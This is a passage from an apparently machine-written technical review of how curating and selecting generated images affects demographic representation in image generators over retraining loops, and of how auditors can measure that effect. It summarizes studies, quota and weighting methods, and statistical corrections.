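KL divergence from the original distribution ≤ −log(1 − m(K − 1))

KL divergence measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The condition means that selected images must make up less than a quarter of the training data when the user chooses from a grid of four, and less than half when the user chooses between two. The CIFAR-10 run used one selected image for every two originals, which satisfies the condition only if the user chose between two images at a time. Keeping 2,500 images out of 50,000 suggests that the user chose from many more than two, so the run probably stayed balanced without being covered by the guarantee.

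The bound is also too loose to rule out the loss of a small group. With K = 4 and one selected image for every six originals, it allows a divergence of up to 0.69. Completely removing a group that makes up 10 percent of the images, while keeping the rest in proportion, produces a divergence of only 0.105. The bound rules out that loss only if there is fewer than about one selected image for every 30 originals.

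If a fixed fraction of the training data is original and the generator learns the training data perfectly, a minority group's share of the generated images can't fall below that fraction of its original share, no matter which images users choose or how many rounds of retraining follow. For example, a group that makes up 10 percent of the original data keeps at least a 5 percent share if half the training data is original, and at least 8.6 percent if six sevenths is.

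Experiments are less reassuring when the fraction of real data shrinks or the generator makes errors. Alemohammad and colleagues kept the full FFHQ collection in one StyleGAN2 loop but added more generated images every round. Quality and variety still declined, but more slowly. They conclude that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline, but in this loop the real photographs also made up a shrinking fraction of the training data.

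When they instead added enough new real data each round, quality and variety stopped declining. A modest amount of generated data even helped, because it carried over information from real images used earlier. In their simulations with normal distributions, less generated data was useful when sampling favoured typical examples more strongly. Developers who select heavily would therefore need to take more care over how many selected images they reuse.

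A study by He and colleagues, which counted men and women, found that making 25, 50 or 75 percent of the training data real reduced the drift towards X-rays of men, and larger fractions helped more. Generating more synthetic images did not help. Combining real data with a quality filter improved FID even when only 25 percent of the data was real. For images, the published evidence for the filter is its FID, so it remains unclear whether the filter kept more or fewer images of women.

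In a test on coloured digits, Wyllie and colleagues found that making half the training data real greatly slowed the deterioration. They also simulated a case in which people stop contributing data when a model serves them badly. The real data then becomes less representative too, which makes it less effective at slowing the deterioration. A developer would therefore need to check each group's share of every new batch of real images.

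### When users' preferences follow the generator

Users may also come to like what they see most often. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this possibility to Ferbach and colleagues' model. It represents each image as a list of features and each user preference as a direction in the space of those features. After every round, the preference moves partway towards the average image the new generator produces.

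If developers train only on selected images, a kind of image with a large enough early lead can take over the output completely, and users' preferences then settle on it. A majority group could benefit in this way even if users initially liked it partly because they saw it more often. The proof applies only when the winning kind starts with more than three quarters of the output and users' preferences already lean clearly towards it, so it doesn't establish what would happen to a group that starts with 55 percent.

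The paper also gives a minimum rate of loss for any number of candidates. With four candidates and a score gap of 0.5, the lower-scoring image's odds relative to the higher-scoring one fall by at least 11 percent per round. The drop can be much larger than this minimum, as in the 10 percent example, where the group's odds fall by about 32 percent in the first round.

With enough original data, the system instead approaches a single stable mix, regardless of where the generator and its users began. The proof's worst-case constant would guarantee stability only if selected images made up less than a sixth of the training data, and less than 1 percent if users chose as sharply as in the 10 percent example. Real systems may be stable well above these limits. Wei and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 images and news text, but not on groups of people.

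Generators from different companies may also be trained on one another's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies this situation. According to Wei and colleagues, it concludes that even well-meant selection can backfire when models interact.

### When some users select maliciously

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider a company that pays people to pick bad images on a competitor's site. Some of the choices then follow a hostile score instead of the score ordinary users follow.

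The average score among ordinary users still rises if the covariance between the two scores is positive, meaning that they tend to favour the same images. If the covariance is negative, the average is no longer guaranteed to rise, and it may swing up and down or move away from its maximum. Wei and Zhang show that this guarantee can also fail when the training set includes real data, and conclude that adding real data alone is not a sufficient defence.

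Real data still offers some protection against such an attack. That result concerns how well the generator satisfies ordinary users, whereas the minimum share described above holds whichever images users choose. If half the training data is original and the generator learns accurately, hostile users could at worst reduce a 10 percent group to 5 percent, which would still be a large loss.

The same mathematics applies when a few users consistently avoid a group, whether or not they intend sabotage. Suppose one choice in ten comes from users who score the group's images 2 points lower, and everyone else is indifferent. With very large K and no original data, a 10 percent group falls to about 6.4 percent after five rounds. The indifferent users don't restore the group's share, because their choices reproduce whatever mix they are shown.

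### Evidence that generated images do not always amplify bias

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) expected generated training images to make later models more biased, but found no consistent pattern. They used the captions from two photograph collections as prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, then replaced 20 to 100 percent of the photographs with the generated images. They trained OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and two captioning models on the resulting datasets.

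As the share of generated images rose, the gap in OpenCLIP's retrieval accuracy between age groups widened, while the gap between men and women narrowed on one of the collections. On that collection, the gap between people with lighter and darker skin stayed about the same. Half of the OpenCLIP results showed no clear trend.

The captioning results were similarly mixed. One test measured how much more easily a classifier could guess a person's skin tone from a model's captions than from the original captions, after removing words that named skin tone. For one captioning model, this measure rose from 1.1 with only real images to 3.1 with only generated ones. For the other model, it was 2.2 in both cases. Neither model showed a steady trend for gender.

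Chen and colleagues suggest that the original photographs were already so unbalanced that Stable Diffusion could do little to worsen the imbalance. In one validation set, 7,466 images showed men and 3,314 showed women. In the other, 3,166 showed people with lighter skin and 318 showed people with darker skin. They also noticed that Stable Diffusion often blurred faces in group scenes. When a person's gender is unclear in an image, a model trained on it is less likely to learn a gender stereotype from it, so some of the improvement may disappear as generators get better at faces.

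This is good evidence against assuming that generated images always make the next model more biased, but weaker evidence about the loop that Ferbach and colleagues describe. The experiment covered a single round, nobody selected among candidate images, and the later models described or matched pictures instead of producing them. The captions also fixed much of the content. A caption that mentions a woman will usually produce a picture of one, whereas a prompt such as "a doctor" leaves the generator to choose the person's gender. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* recommends filtering the original photographs for bias as well, since they can be as unbalanced as the generated ones.

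Training on deliberately balanced generated images can reduce bias. *SynthFaces* (2026) describes a large collection of generated people with equal numbers across age, race and gender labels. Models trained on it gave more equal results across groups in tasks such as face recognition. The equal numbers did not guarantee equal variety within each group, because the image generators may depict some combinations of labels less faithfully or in fewer ways.

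Results from text are closer to what Chen and colleagues had expected. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon (2026)* reports that demographic gaps in language models grew as the models trained on synthetic text, even though a standard measure of their language skill improved. The gaps grew more steadily when the same model was updated repeatedly. Chen and colleagues trained on generated images only once, so their experiment could not have detected such a build-up.

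## Experiments that use selection to restore representation

Selection can also raise a group's share. In the retraining experiments, STAR did this by filling quotas in each training batch. A developer can do the same with finished images, given a target share for each group, a group label for each candidate image and enough candidates to fill the quotas.

### Quotas and balancing weights

With a quota, the developer gives each group a set number of places in the final set and fills them with that group's highest-scoring images. The score ranks images only within each group, so a score gap between groups no longer affects their shares. Quotas replace the groups' shares before selection with target shares, whereas separate cut-offs that keep the same percentage of every group would preserve them.

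Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of a generator's images, and the developer wants it to fill 5 of 10 places. Finding five images of that group takes 50 candidates on average. But a pool of 50 contains fewer than five such images 43 percent of the time, and the developer needs 89 candidates for a 95 percent chance of getting at least five.

The quota also weakens quality control for the smaller group. A typical pool of 50 contains five images of that group and 45 of the other. The developer has to keep all five but can pick the best five of the 45. Picking the best five of 45 for the smaller group too would take about 450 candidates.

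The other method is to resample the pool, giving each image a weight:

weight = target share / raw share

Equal shares require a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 for each image of the 10 percent group and 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for every other image. In a pool of 100, ten images carry half of the total weight, which reduces the effective sample size to about 36. If the program draws 100 images with these weights, it copies each of the ten about five times. A developer who wants equal shares without copies can keep at most 20 of the 100 images.

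These weights correct for the group's raw share but not for a biased score. If the program also uses the softmax rule and the group's images score 0.5 lower, the group's share approaches 38 percent instead of 50. To reach 50 percent, the developer has to divide the target by the share that selection by score alone would produce, which is 6.3 percent in this example.

Neither method works for a group that is absent from the pool. There are no images to fill a quota, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Generating more candidates may help if the generator draws the group occasionally, but at a raw share of 0.1 percent, filling five places takes 5,000 candidates on average. If the generator never draws the group for that prompt, the developer has to change the prompt, the settings or the generator.

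### Matching a fast generator to a slower one

Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, tested selection as a way to restore a lost mix of colours. They compared 14 fast generators with the slower models they are meant to replace. A fast generator might draw good cars but in a different mix of colours. Averaged over 48 kinds of object, the total variation distance between the colour mixes ranged from 0.054 to 0.303 after a correction for sampling noise.

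They then tried to reduce this gap for three of the fast generators. For each object, their program set a target by counting the colours in half of the slower model's images, and generated 128 candidates with the fast model. It discarded candidates with low CLIP scores and picked 32 whose colours best matched the target. The researchers used the other half of the slower model's images to measure the result.

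| Selection method | SDXL-Turbo | DMD2 | FLUX.1-schnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quality only | 1.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Colour quotas | 12.7% | 15.1% | 38.9% |
| DefaultShift's method | 14.8% | 16.8% | 44.8% |
| Best possible choice from the same pool | 19.1% | 21.7% | 51.8% |

The table shows how much each method reduced the colour gap. Choosing images only for quality barely helped, while simple quotas achieved most of the improvement. The reductions from DefaultShift's method were smaller when people labelled the colours (10.3, 11.7 and 35.1 percent). This is unsurprising because the program chose images using a vision-language model's labels, so some of that model's mistakes counted as successes.

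Even the best possible choice left at least about half of the gap. Some of what remained is probably noise, since each target came from only 16 images spread over 11 possible colours. Some colours may also have been missing from the candidate pools.

The selected images were not materially worse on any quality measure, including human preference. Selecting from four candidates for each place in the final set took 0.652 times as much computation as using the slower model, compared with 0.148 times for the fast model without selection. These figures do not appear to include the slower model's images that set the target. Generating 32 of those takes as much computation as producing the whole final set with the slower model. If the developer uses them only as a target, selection starts to save computation with the third set of 32 images for the same prompt.

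Yin and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise objects in the images. On a test set with equal numbers of each colour, accuracy was 72.1 percent after training on random images from the fast generator and 76.4 percent after training on selected ones. The lowest accuracy for any colour rose from 59.8 to 67.3 percent. On a test set with ordinary colour frequencies, the gain was only 1.1 points and could be due to chance, so a developer who used only that test set could miss most of the benefit.

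The demographic part of the study measured the gender and skin tone of people in images generated from 32 occupation prompts, but it did not test selection on those images. SDXL-Turbo's gender imbalance was 0.070 higher on the study's scale than that of Stable Diffusion XL, the slower model it replaces. The two models' mixes of skin tones also differed, by a distance of 0.111. Two other fast versions of Stable Diffusion XL showed no clear change in gender imbalance, and a fast version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was slightly less imbalanced than the original.

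Selecting images to match the slower model would correct only the change caused by the replacement. In Gupta and Brown's audit, 81 percent of the people Stable Diffusion XL drew for 20 occupations were labelled male, so images that matched that model perfectly would still be heavily male.

### Adding rare images to the pool

When a group is too rare to select, a developer can try to generate more images of it. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) divide the images they generate among prompts that each name a group, such as "a doctor with dark skin". In their test on high-status jobs, the share of images showing the two darkest of six skin types rose from under 2 percent to 30 percent, close to the one-third target.

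This approach depends on how the generator responds to the added words. For the same jobs, 78 percent of the images from an earlier prompting method showed people with the two darkest skin types. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions often mention dark skin but seldom light skin, so asking for dark skin changes the image much more than asking for light skin does.

d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, instead apply quotas during generation, so no finished images have to be thrown away. At each step, their program assigns every unfinished image to a group, choosing the assignment that best fits the images while meeting the quotas. It then pushes each image towards its assigned group. In one example, three of six women became men, but all six faces ended up looking straight at the camera. The researchers added a second adjustment that favours rarer images to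 restore variety.

*Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization* (Um and Ye, 2024) presents MinorityPrompt, a method that pushes a generator towards images it rarely produces. The method adds a made-up word to the prompt and adjusts the word's numerical representation during generation. At intervals, the program predicts the finished image, adds noise to the prediction and has the generator reconstruct it using the original prompt. Unusual features tend to disappear in the reconstruction, so the program adjusts the word to increase the difference between the prediction and its reconstruction.

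The effect on quality varied between generators. On SDXL-Lightning, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, the share of images that fell within the range of real photographs dropped from 53 to 48 percent, and the share of real photographs with a close match among the generated images fell from 67 to 58 percent. PickScore hardly changed. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the first measure rose from 59 to 60 percent and the second fell from 78 to 76 percent. Some loss on these measures is expected because unusual images resemble fewer photographs.

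Um and Ye use "minority" to mean any image that the generator is unlikely to produce for a prompt, whether or not it shows someone from a minority group. An image can be unlikely because of a crowded background or an odd camera angle. A plain portrait of a female doctor may be more likely than a cluttered portrait of a male one, even if the generator draws far fewer women overall. Um and Ye show examples in which people became older or were no longer white, but their main comparisons do not count people by group. The method might therefore increase variety without changing any group's share.

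### Changing the score

Developers can also correct the criterion itself. Mannering and colleagues tried to remove the influence of attractiveness from scores with a simple adjustment:

adjusted score = score + β₀ × attractiveness + β₁

The researchers used the same attractiveness model as in their optimisation experiments. They chose β₀ and β₁ so that the adjusted score would contain as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original score. They fitted the adjustment on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on another 9,000 from each.

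The correlation between HPS version 3 scores and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09 for images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Across all 20 combinations of generator and scoring model, the correlations fell from a range of 0.07 to 0.35 to a range of −0.01 to 0.11.

The study did not count the people in images selected with the adjusted scores, but the earlier example of a 10 percent group whose faces people rate as less attractive gives a rough idea of the effect. With the same cut-off, the group's share would be about 7.9 percent at a correlation of 0.33 and about 9.4 percent at 0.09.

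The adjustment does not remove score gaps between groups whose faces are equally attractive. It also reflects the tastes of the people whose ratings trained the attractiveness model. Mannering and colleagues consider their finding about instructions to raters more durable, because better instructions can reduce the bias before it enters the training data.

Cai and colleagues took a more direct approach, using the reward model they had trained to prefer women. It lowered men's share of the videos from 90 to 65 percent. The share fell to 55 percent in videos of East Asian people but only to 70 percent in videos of Black people.

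They chose not to train a neutral reward model because they expected it to reinforce the generator's existing bias. Under the selection formula, a neutral score would probably leave the imbalance unchanged. In either case, correcting the imbalance requires a score that favors the underrepresented group. Such a score works like the balancing weights in the earlier example. Raising women's share from 10 to 50 percent means multiplying their odds by nine, which is the ratio between the weights of 5 and 0.56.

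A correction of that size suits only a generator with that imbalance. If a generator already produced equal numbers of women and men, the same correction would raise the share of women to 90 percent. Cai and colleagues suggest adjusting the proportions of pairs won by men and by women until the output is balanced, but they tested only the two extremes.

### Who chooses the target?

Critics can object that a developer who sets a target is imposing a personal view of how society should look. The choice of target can make a large difference. In an example from Nizam and Davis, a language model looked up the racial mix of doctors and returned 55.2 percent White, 19.7 percent Asian, 5.8 percent Black and 19.3 percent other. An equal split across these four categories would require more than four times as many Black doctors.

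Leaving the output alone is also a choice, because the training data and the selection criterion then determine the mix of groups. Nizam and Davis argue that users should be able to choose the target and that developers should report both the target and how closely the images match it. This makes disagreements easier to see but does not settle them. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that a user could choose a target that excludes a group. Cai and colleagues recommend consulting the affected communities, since a score that can favour a group can also be used to remove it.

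Official statistics are not always a neutral target either. For "a person with a criminal record", Nizam and Davis aim for equal shares of six skin types instead of matching US arrest records, because those records partly reflect how the police operate.

### Errors in group labels

Labelling errors can leave a group short of its quota. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of a pool and a classifier mislabels 4 percent of images in each direction. About 27 percent of the images it assigns to the group would then show people outside the group, so a quota meant to give the group half the selected images would give it only about 37 percent.

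A biased score makes this worse. If the group's images score half a standard deviation lower, the mislabelled images tend to rank near the top of the group's list. With a cut-off of 1, they would make up nearly half of the images filling the group's quota. Someone measuring shares can use known error rates to correct the totals, but not to identify which images are mislabelled. A person could check the images chosen for the smaller group, which is much less work than checking the whole pool.

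Nizam and Davis measure skin tone rather than infer race from faces, but skin tone is not enough to confirm that the images meet a target defined by race.

### When a fixed balance would be wrong

Some prompts imply a particular demographic mix. A picture of the signers of the US Declaration of Independence should show white men, and equal racial shares would make little sense for a wedding in a Nigerian village. A prompt that names a person's race or gender should also override any general quota.

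One solution is to apply targets only to characteristics that the prompt doesn't specify. Mannering and colleagues use this rule for attractiveness, which they think should affect a score only when it is specified in the prompt. The colour experiments also suggest that targets matter most when the prompt doesn't specify the characteristic. When Yin and colleagues named a colour in the prompt, the gap between fast and slow generators shrank by 74 to 90 percent.

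Historical prompts are harder because they often leave race and gender unstated even though the facts determine them. A system would have to recognise this and look up the right answer. Nizam and Davis's system falls back on equal shares of skin types when its language model finds no reliable statistics. That default may be reasonable for "a smiling person", but it would produce false images of a historical event.

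## How to measure the effect of a selection step

Developers need to know how much selection changes each group's share before they can set a sensible quota or correct a score. Measuring this is simple in principle, but it requires the rejected images, which outside auditors rarely see.

### Comparing the pool with the images kept

The auditor picks a set of prompts, generates the same number of candidates for each and saves every image, including any that a safety filter blocks. A person or classifier then labels the perceived group in each image without knowing which images the selection step kept. The effect of selection is the difference between a group's share of all the candidates and its share of the selected images. Both shares come from the same prompts, seeds and settings, so none of these can explain the difference.

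The auditor should count images without a clear label as a separate category, to see whether they are rejected more often than other images.

As a control, a program randomly picks as many images for each prompt as the criterion kept, and repeats this about a thousand times. The group's average share across these repeats is the share it would have if the criterion ignored what the images show, and the spread indicates how much the share could vary by chance. In the earlier example of nurses and engineers, a filter lowered women's share from 50 to 35 percent. Random selection with the same numbers per prompt would also give 35 percent, so the auditor would know that women's share fell because the filter favoured engineers over nurses, not because it favoured men over women within either job.

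*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses a similar control for text. For each of 400 prompts per audience, it compares the highest-scoring of 16 answers with another of the 16 chosen at random. Selection brought only a modest benefit, plausibly because the answers were too alike. Images generated from the same prompt can also be too alike, so the auditor should report how many prompts produced people from more than one group.

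This test captures everything that affects selection in practice, including any flaws in how the generator draws a group. An auditor who finds a loss of representation can then use matched-image tests to look for its cause.

### Repeating the test at several values of N

A stricter cut-off or a larger N can greatly increase a small loss of minority representation, so testing a single setting is not enough. An auditor who has saved every image and its score can test several cut-offs with little extra work.

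Generating a new pool of images for each N would take a lot of compute when measuring best-of-N selection. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) instead generates 50 images per prompt once. For each N, it draws 200 random subsets of N images, keeps the highest-scoring image in each and averages the results. The paper uses this method to measure how well images follow their prompts, but an auditor could also use it to count perceived groups among the selected images.

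The paper acknowledges that this method understates the uncertainty because the subsets overlap, and the problem grows with N. The top-scoring image of the 50 is selected whenever a subset includes it, which happens 8 percent of the time at N = 4 and 50 percent at N = 25. At N = 25, one of the top two images is selected in about three quarters of the draws, so the result for that prompt depends mostly on who appears in those two images. At N = 50, every subset is the whole pool, and the spread between draws falls to zero. The pool should therefore be many times larger than the largest N, or the auditor should use many prompts.

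### Separating selection from earlier steps

If the auditor also knows the training share, the same calculation can separate the generator's effect from the effect of selection. In the example of the doctors, where women's share fell from 30 to 25 and then to 18 percent, the odds are:

| Step | Odds before | Odds after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data to candidate pool | 3/7 | 1/3 | × 0.78 |
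| Candidate pool to selected set | 1/3 | 2/9 | × 0.67 |
| Both steps | 3/7 | 2/9 | × 0.52 |

The changes multiply, so their logarithms add up. On that scale, selection accounts for about 62 percent of the total loss.

Percentage points are easier to read than changes in odds but harder to compare between groups. A criterion that multiplies a group's odds by two thirds lowers a 50 percent share to 40 percent and a 10 percent share to 6.9 percent. The larger group appears to lose about three times as much, although its odds fall by the same factor. A report should therefore give the shares along with the change in odds.

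### Which training images to compare with

The training share is hard to define because the training data contains many kinds of caption. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested how much this matters. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training images whose captions named the job. They then had Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate 500 images for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used CLIP to label perceived gender. Their measure of amplification was:

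amplification = |women's share of generated images − 50| − |women's share of training images − 50|

A positive value means the generated images were further from an even split than the training images were. The researchers left out occupations in which the majority gender switched.

| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the job | 12.57 points |
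| Captions that do not state a gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 points |
| Any caption that names the job, also used as the prompt | 0.68 points |

Captions often include a person's gender when it is unusual for the job. Among training images of mechanics, 68 percent of those showing women had captions that included gender, compared with 30 percent of those showing men. A prompt containing only the word "mechanic" therefore resembles captions whose images mostly show men. The same word can also have different meanings in captions and prompts. In the training data, a "president" might run a local business association, but the generator usually drew a head of state.

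About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared when Seshadri and colleagues compared the prompts with similar captions. The 0.68 figure is less informative than it looks, because many captions specified the gender to draw. For captions that did not specify gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Some of the remaining 4.35 points may be real amplification, or the matched captions may still differ from the prompts in ways the researchers did not measure.

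The best comparison depends on the question. Training images with captions similar to the prompt are the right reference for whether the generator departs from what it learned. All the training images are a reasonable reference for whether users see fewer female engineers than the training data contains. In one of the paper's examples, women made up 25 percent of all training images of engineers, but only 10 percent of both the generated images and the training images whose captions stated no gender. The generator therefore cut women's odds to a third of those in the full training set, but left them unchanged relative to the images whose captions stated no gender.

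The measured effect of selection is the same in both cases because the measurement compares the pool with the images kept from it. The effect can still depend on the prompt. In the same study, women's share of generated attorneys ranged from 9.4 percent for "A portrait photo of an attorney" to 65.1 percent for "A photo of an attorney at work". An auditor should test several wordings and compare each selected set only with the pool generated from the same wording.

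A high correlation between training and generated shares does not rule out amplification. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) measures how well the gender balance of a category in the training data predicts its balance in Stable Diffusion's images. The prediction could be very accurate even if the generator made every imbalance worse by a similar amount.

### Choosing a measure

Four measures are useful for comparing the pool with the selected set, but each can miss an important change.

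| Measure | Calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | The group's selection rate divided by everyone else's | Whether the final mix is balanced |
| Total variation distance | Half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares | Which groups gained or lost |
| Deviation from equal shares | The group's share minus 1 divided by the number of groups | Losses among the other groups |
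| Diversity index | 1 minus the sum of the squared shares | Which groups are present |

Suppose three groups make up 80, 10 and 10 percent of a pool, and 70, 30 and 0 percent of the selected set. The third group has disappeared, but three measures suggest an improvement. The largest group's deviation from equal shares falls from 47 to 37 points, the diversity index rises from 0.34 to 0.42, and the total variation distance from equal shares falls from 0.47 to 0.37. The distance between the pool and the selected set is 0.20, which indicates a large change but not which group was lost. Only the selection-rate ratio shows that it was the third group, whose ratio is zero.

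The selection-rate ratio can be 1 even when both the pool and the selected set are 95 percent male, and it is undefined for a group that is missing from the pool.

An auditor who measures deviation from equal shares has to fix the list of groups in advance. Otherwise, a group's disappearance can look like an improvement, as it did in Cai and colleagues' video results. Their gender measure, men minus women as a fraction of the total, can also mislead when a researcher averages it over activities. If a generator drew only men fishing and only women baking, the average would be zero.

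None of these measures detects a loss of variety within a group. Selection could keep the right number of images from a group even if their faces were nearly identical. Mucher and colleagues measured how much more alike faces within a group were than faces from different groups. By this measure, the images that their classifier labelled Black were the most uniform in all three generators. Comparing this measure before and after selection would be worthwhile.

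### Why the average score can improve

The average quality score nearly always rises after selection, because the criterion keeps high-scoring images. A developer can learn almost nothing about small groups from that rise. If a group makes up 10 percent of a pool and its images score half a standard deviation lower, removing the whole group raises the average by only 0.05 standard deviations. Strict best-of-4 selection raises it by about one standard deviation regardless, so a developer watching the average would not notice the loss.

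Measures that compare whole sets of images can also miss a loss of minority representation. Maluleke and colleagues found nearly identical FID values for generators with very different racial mixes. General measures of variety can't replace counting the people from each group either. Rawal and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains, and found that methods with more varied candidate pools tended to produce better final images. But backgrounds and camera angles also affect the Vendi score, so it could rise while the people became more alike.

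### How many images the test needs

Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of a pool of 4,000 images, and a criterion keeps 1,000 images, of which 63 show the group. The selected share is 6.3 percent, and its standard error is:

√(0.063 × 0.937 / 1,000) = 0.0077

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 4.8 to 7.8 percent. Selecting 1,000 images at random from this pool would usually give 8.4 to 11.6 percent. It would give 6.3 percent or less in fewer than one draw in 100,000, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the loss.

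The raw share is also an estimate of what the generator would produce in the long run. The raw and selected shares are not independent, because the pool includes the kept images. The simplest way to allow for this is to compare the kept images with the rejected ones. The group makes up 337 of the 3,000 rejected images, or 11.2 percent. Using this comparison, the estimated fall from raw to selected share is 3.7 percentage points, with an interval from 2.3 to 5.1.

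This kind of interval fails for very small counts. If none of 100 selected images shows the group, the standard error is zero, and the interval wrongly implies certainty. The Wilson interval, which *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* uses for its comparisons, runs from 0 to 3.7 percent in this case.

The groups most at risk of disappearing are the hardest to test because small groups need far more images. An auditor would need roughly 460 selected images for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 6.3 percent, and about 4,400 for a group that starts at 1 percent and has the same selection-rate ratio. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compared selected with random medical images, but left out combinations of demographic groups with fewer than 120 images because the comparison was unstable. These included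 four of the eight combinations that the researchers had withheld from training, which were the rarest in the study.

### When prompts make the interval wider

The calculation above treats the 1,000 selected images as independent. If they come from only 50 prompts, with 20 images each, they probably are not, because images from one prompt tend to show similar people. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

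1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of images per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the group labels of images from the same prompt. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large, and the interval widens to between 3.7 and 8.9 percent. If the 1,000 images came from 1,000 prompts, m would be 1 and the interval would not change.

This correction matters when the auditor wants to generalize beyond the tested prompts. For Flux Schnell, Mucher and colleagues report an average total variation distance of 0.310 from census shares, with a 95 percent interval from 0.309 to 0.320. But the distances had a standard deviation of 0.174. If that is the spread across the 150 prompts, another set of similar prompts could easily give an average 0.03 higher or lower. The published interval seems to reflect only random variation between images generated from the same prompts.

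A practical alternative to the formula is to resample whole prompts, as Dai and colleagues did with the scenes in IMPLICIT-Bench. The auditor draws prompts at random with replacement, takes all their images, recalculates the result and repeats this 1,000 times. If the auditor recalculates the raw and selected shares together in each round, differences between prompts that affect both shares largely cancel out.

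Testing many settings also requires a wider interval, because one of them may look bad by chance. Rahman and colleagues reused the same starting noise at every guidance scale and calculated a margin that covers all the scales at once. With 1,000 images at each of eight scales, their formula gives a margin of about 5 points at 90 percent confidence. That is narrow enough to detect a large gender imbalance but too wide for a group whose share is only 6.3 percent. A normal approximation that also allows for eight comparisons would reduce the margin for that group to about 2 points.

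### Correcting for labelling errors

More images reduce sampling error but not labelling error. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 90 percent of the group's images, a rate called its sensitivity, and wrongly assigns 3 percent of other images to the group. The share it reports is:

reported share = 0.90 × true share + 0.03 × (1 − true share)

If a group's true share is 10 percent before selection and 6.3 percent after, the classifier measures 11.7 and 8.5 percent. The group lost 37 percent of its share, but the measured loss is about 27 percent. The measured selection-rate ratio is 0.70, while the true ratio is 0.61. Images wrongly assigned to the group offset part of its measured loss, which makes the selection criterion look less biased than it is.

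Solving the equation for the true share gives a correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives for medical data:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the selected set, the corrected share is (0.085 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 6.3 percent. The correction also widens the sampling interval to about 4.3 to 8.3 percent. If the reported share is below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative share, a sign that the group is too small for the classifier to measure.

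The error rates are estimates, and the false-positive rate matters most for a small group. If it were 4 percent instead of 3, the selected share would be 5.2 percent. Estimating it to within one percentage point takes trusted labels for about 1,100 images of people outside the group. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several common ways of calculating the interval treat the error rates as known exactly. Rogan and Gladen's method accounts for their uncertainty but performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. An auditor can instead resample both the trusted labels and the main images, repeating the whole calculation each time.

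Even a very accurate classifier may need this correction. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had crowd workers label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators, then compared the true shares from these labels with the estimates from several classifiers. The most accurate classifier identified gender correctly about 97 percent of the time, but its estimate of one gender's share was off by 4.98 percent of the true value. A classifier's errors cancel only if it mislabels equal numbers of women and men. Earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of 0.32 to 2.35 percent, which are smaller than the 4.98 percent error.

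CLEAM, a correction by Teo and colleagues, builds on the same equation and reduced the error from 4.98 to 0.62 percent. For Stable Diffusion, they measured CLIP's error rates on real celebrity portraits and applied those rates to the generated faces. This worked well because the portraits and the generated faces were similar.

The classifier's error rates may differ between the kept and rejected images. Suppose the criterion keeps only sharp faces, and the false-positive rate among them is 1 percent instead of 3. The classifier would then report a selected share of 6.6 percent, and correcting it with the pool's rates would give 4.1 percent, which overstates the loss. The auditor should therefore have people label a random sample from each group and calculate the error rates separately.

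### Using one model to select and to evaluate

A developer may also want to know whether selection improved the images enough to justify a loss of representation. Rawal and colleagues warn against measuring that improvement with the scoring model that chose the images. They selected images with several models and evaluated the results with three, and the gains were largest when the same model selected and evaluated the images. Those gains over no selection were 270 percent for ImageReward, 40 percent for HPS version 3 and 26 percent for VQAScore.

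These percentages exaggerate the differences between the models, because ImageReward's average started low and even a moderate rise from a low average is a large percentage. The pattern still makes sense, because a model that overrates certain images will both select them and score them highly afterwards. When Rawal and colleagues selected images with general vision-language models instead, all three evaluations improved by 6 to 14 percent.

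Counts of people can have the same problem when one model both scores the images and labels the people in them, as CLIP did in the noise-optimisation experiment. Human labels or a classifier unrelated to the selection criterion avoid this.

IMPLICIT-Bench shows that the measured effect of an intervention can depend heavily on the evaluator. Dai and colleagues tested four ways of making images less stereotypical, each using information about the stereotype that the prompt evokes. They scored the results for both low bias and match to the prompt. Three methods improved this combined score by 6.1 to 13.5 points when the evaluator was Qwen3-VL, which had also been used to build the benchmark and write some of the revised prompts. InternVL3 had not been used for either task. Its ratings showed less stereotyping with all four methods, but no significant improvement in the combined score. An independent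 evaluator is not necessarily reliable, though. InternVL3's ratings had a correlation of only 0.46 with human ratings, compared with 0.76 for Qwen3-VL.

### Prompts chosen because they produced stereotypes

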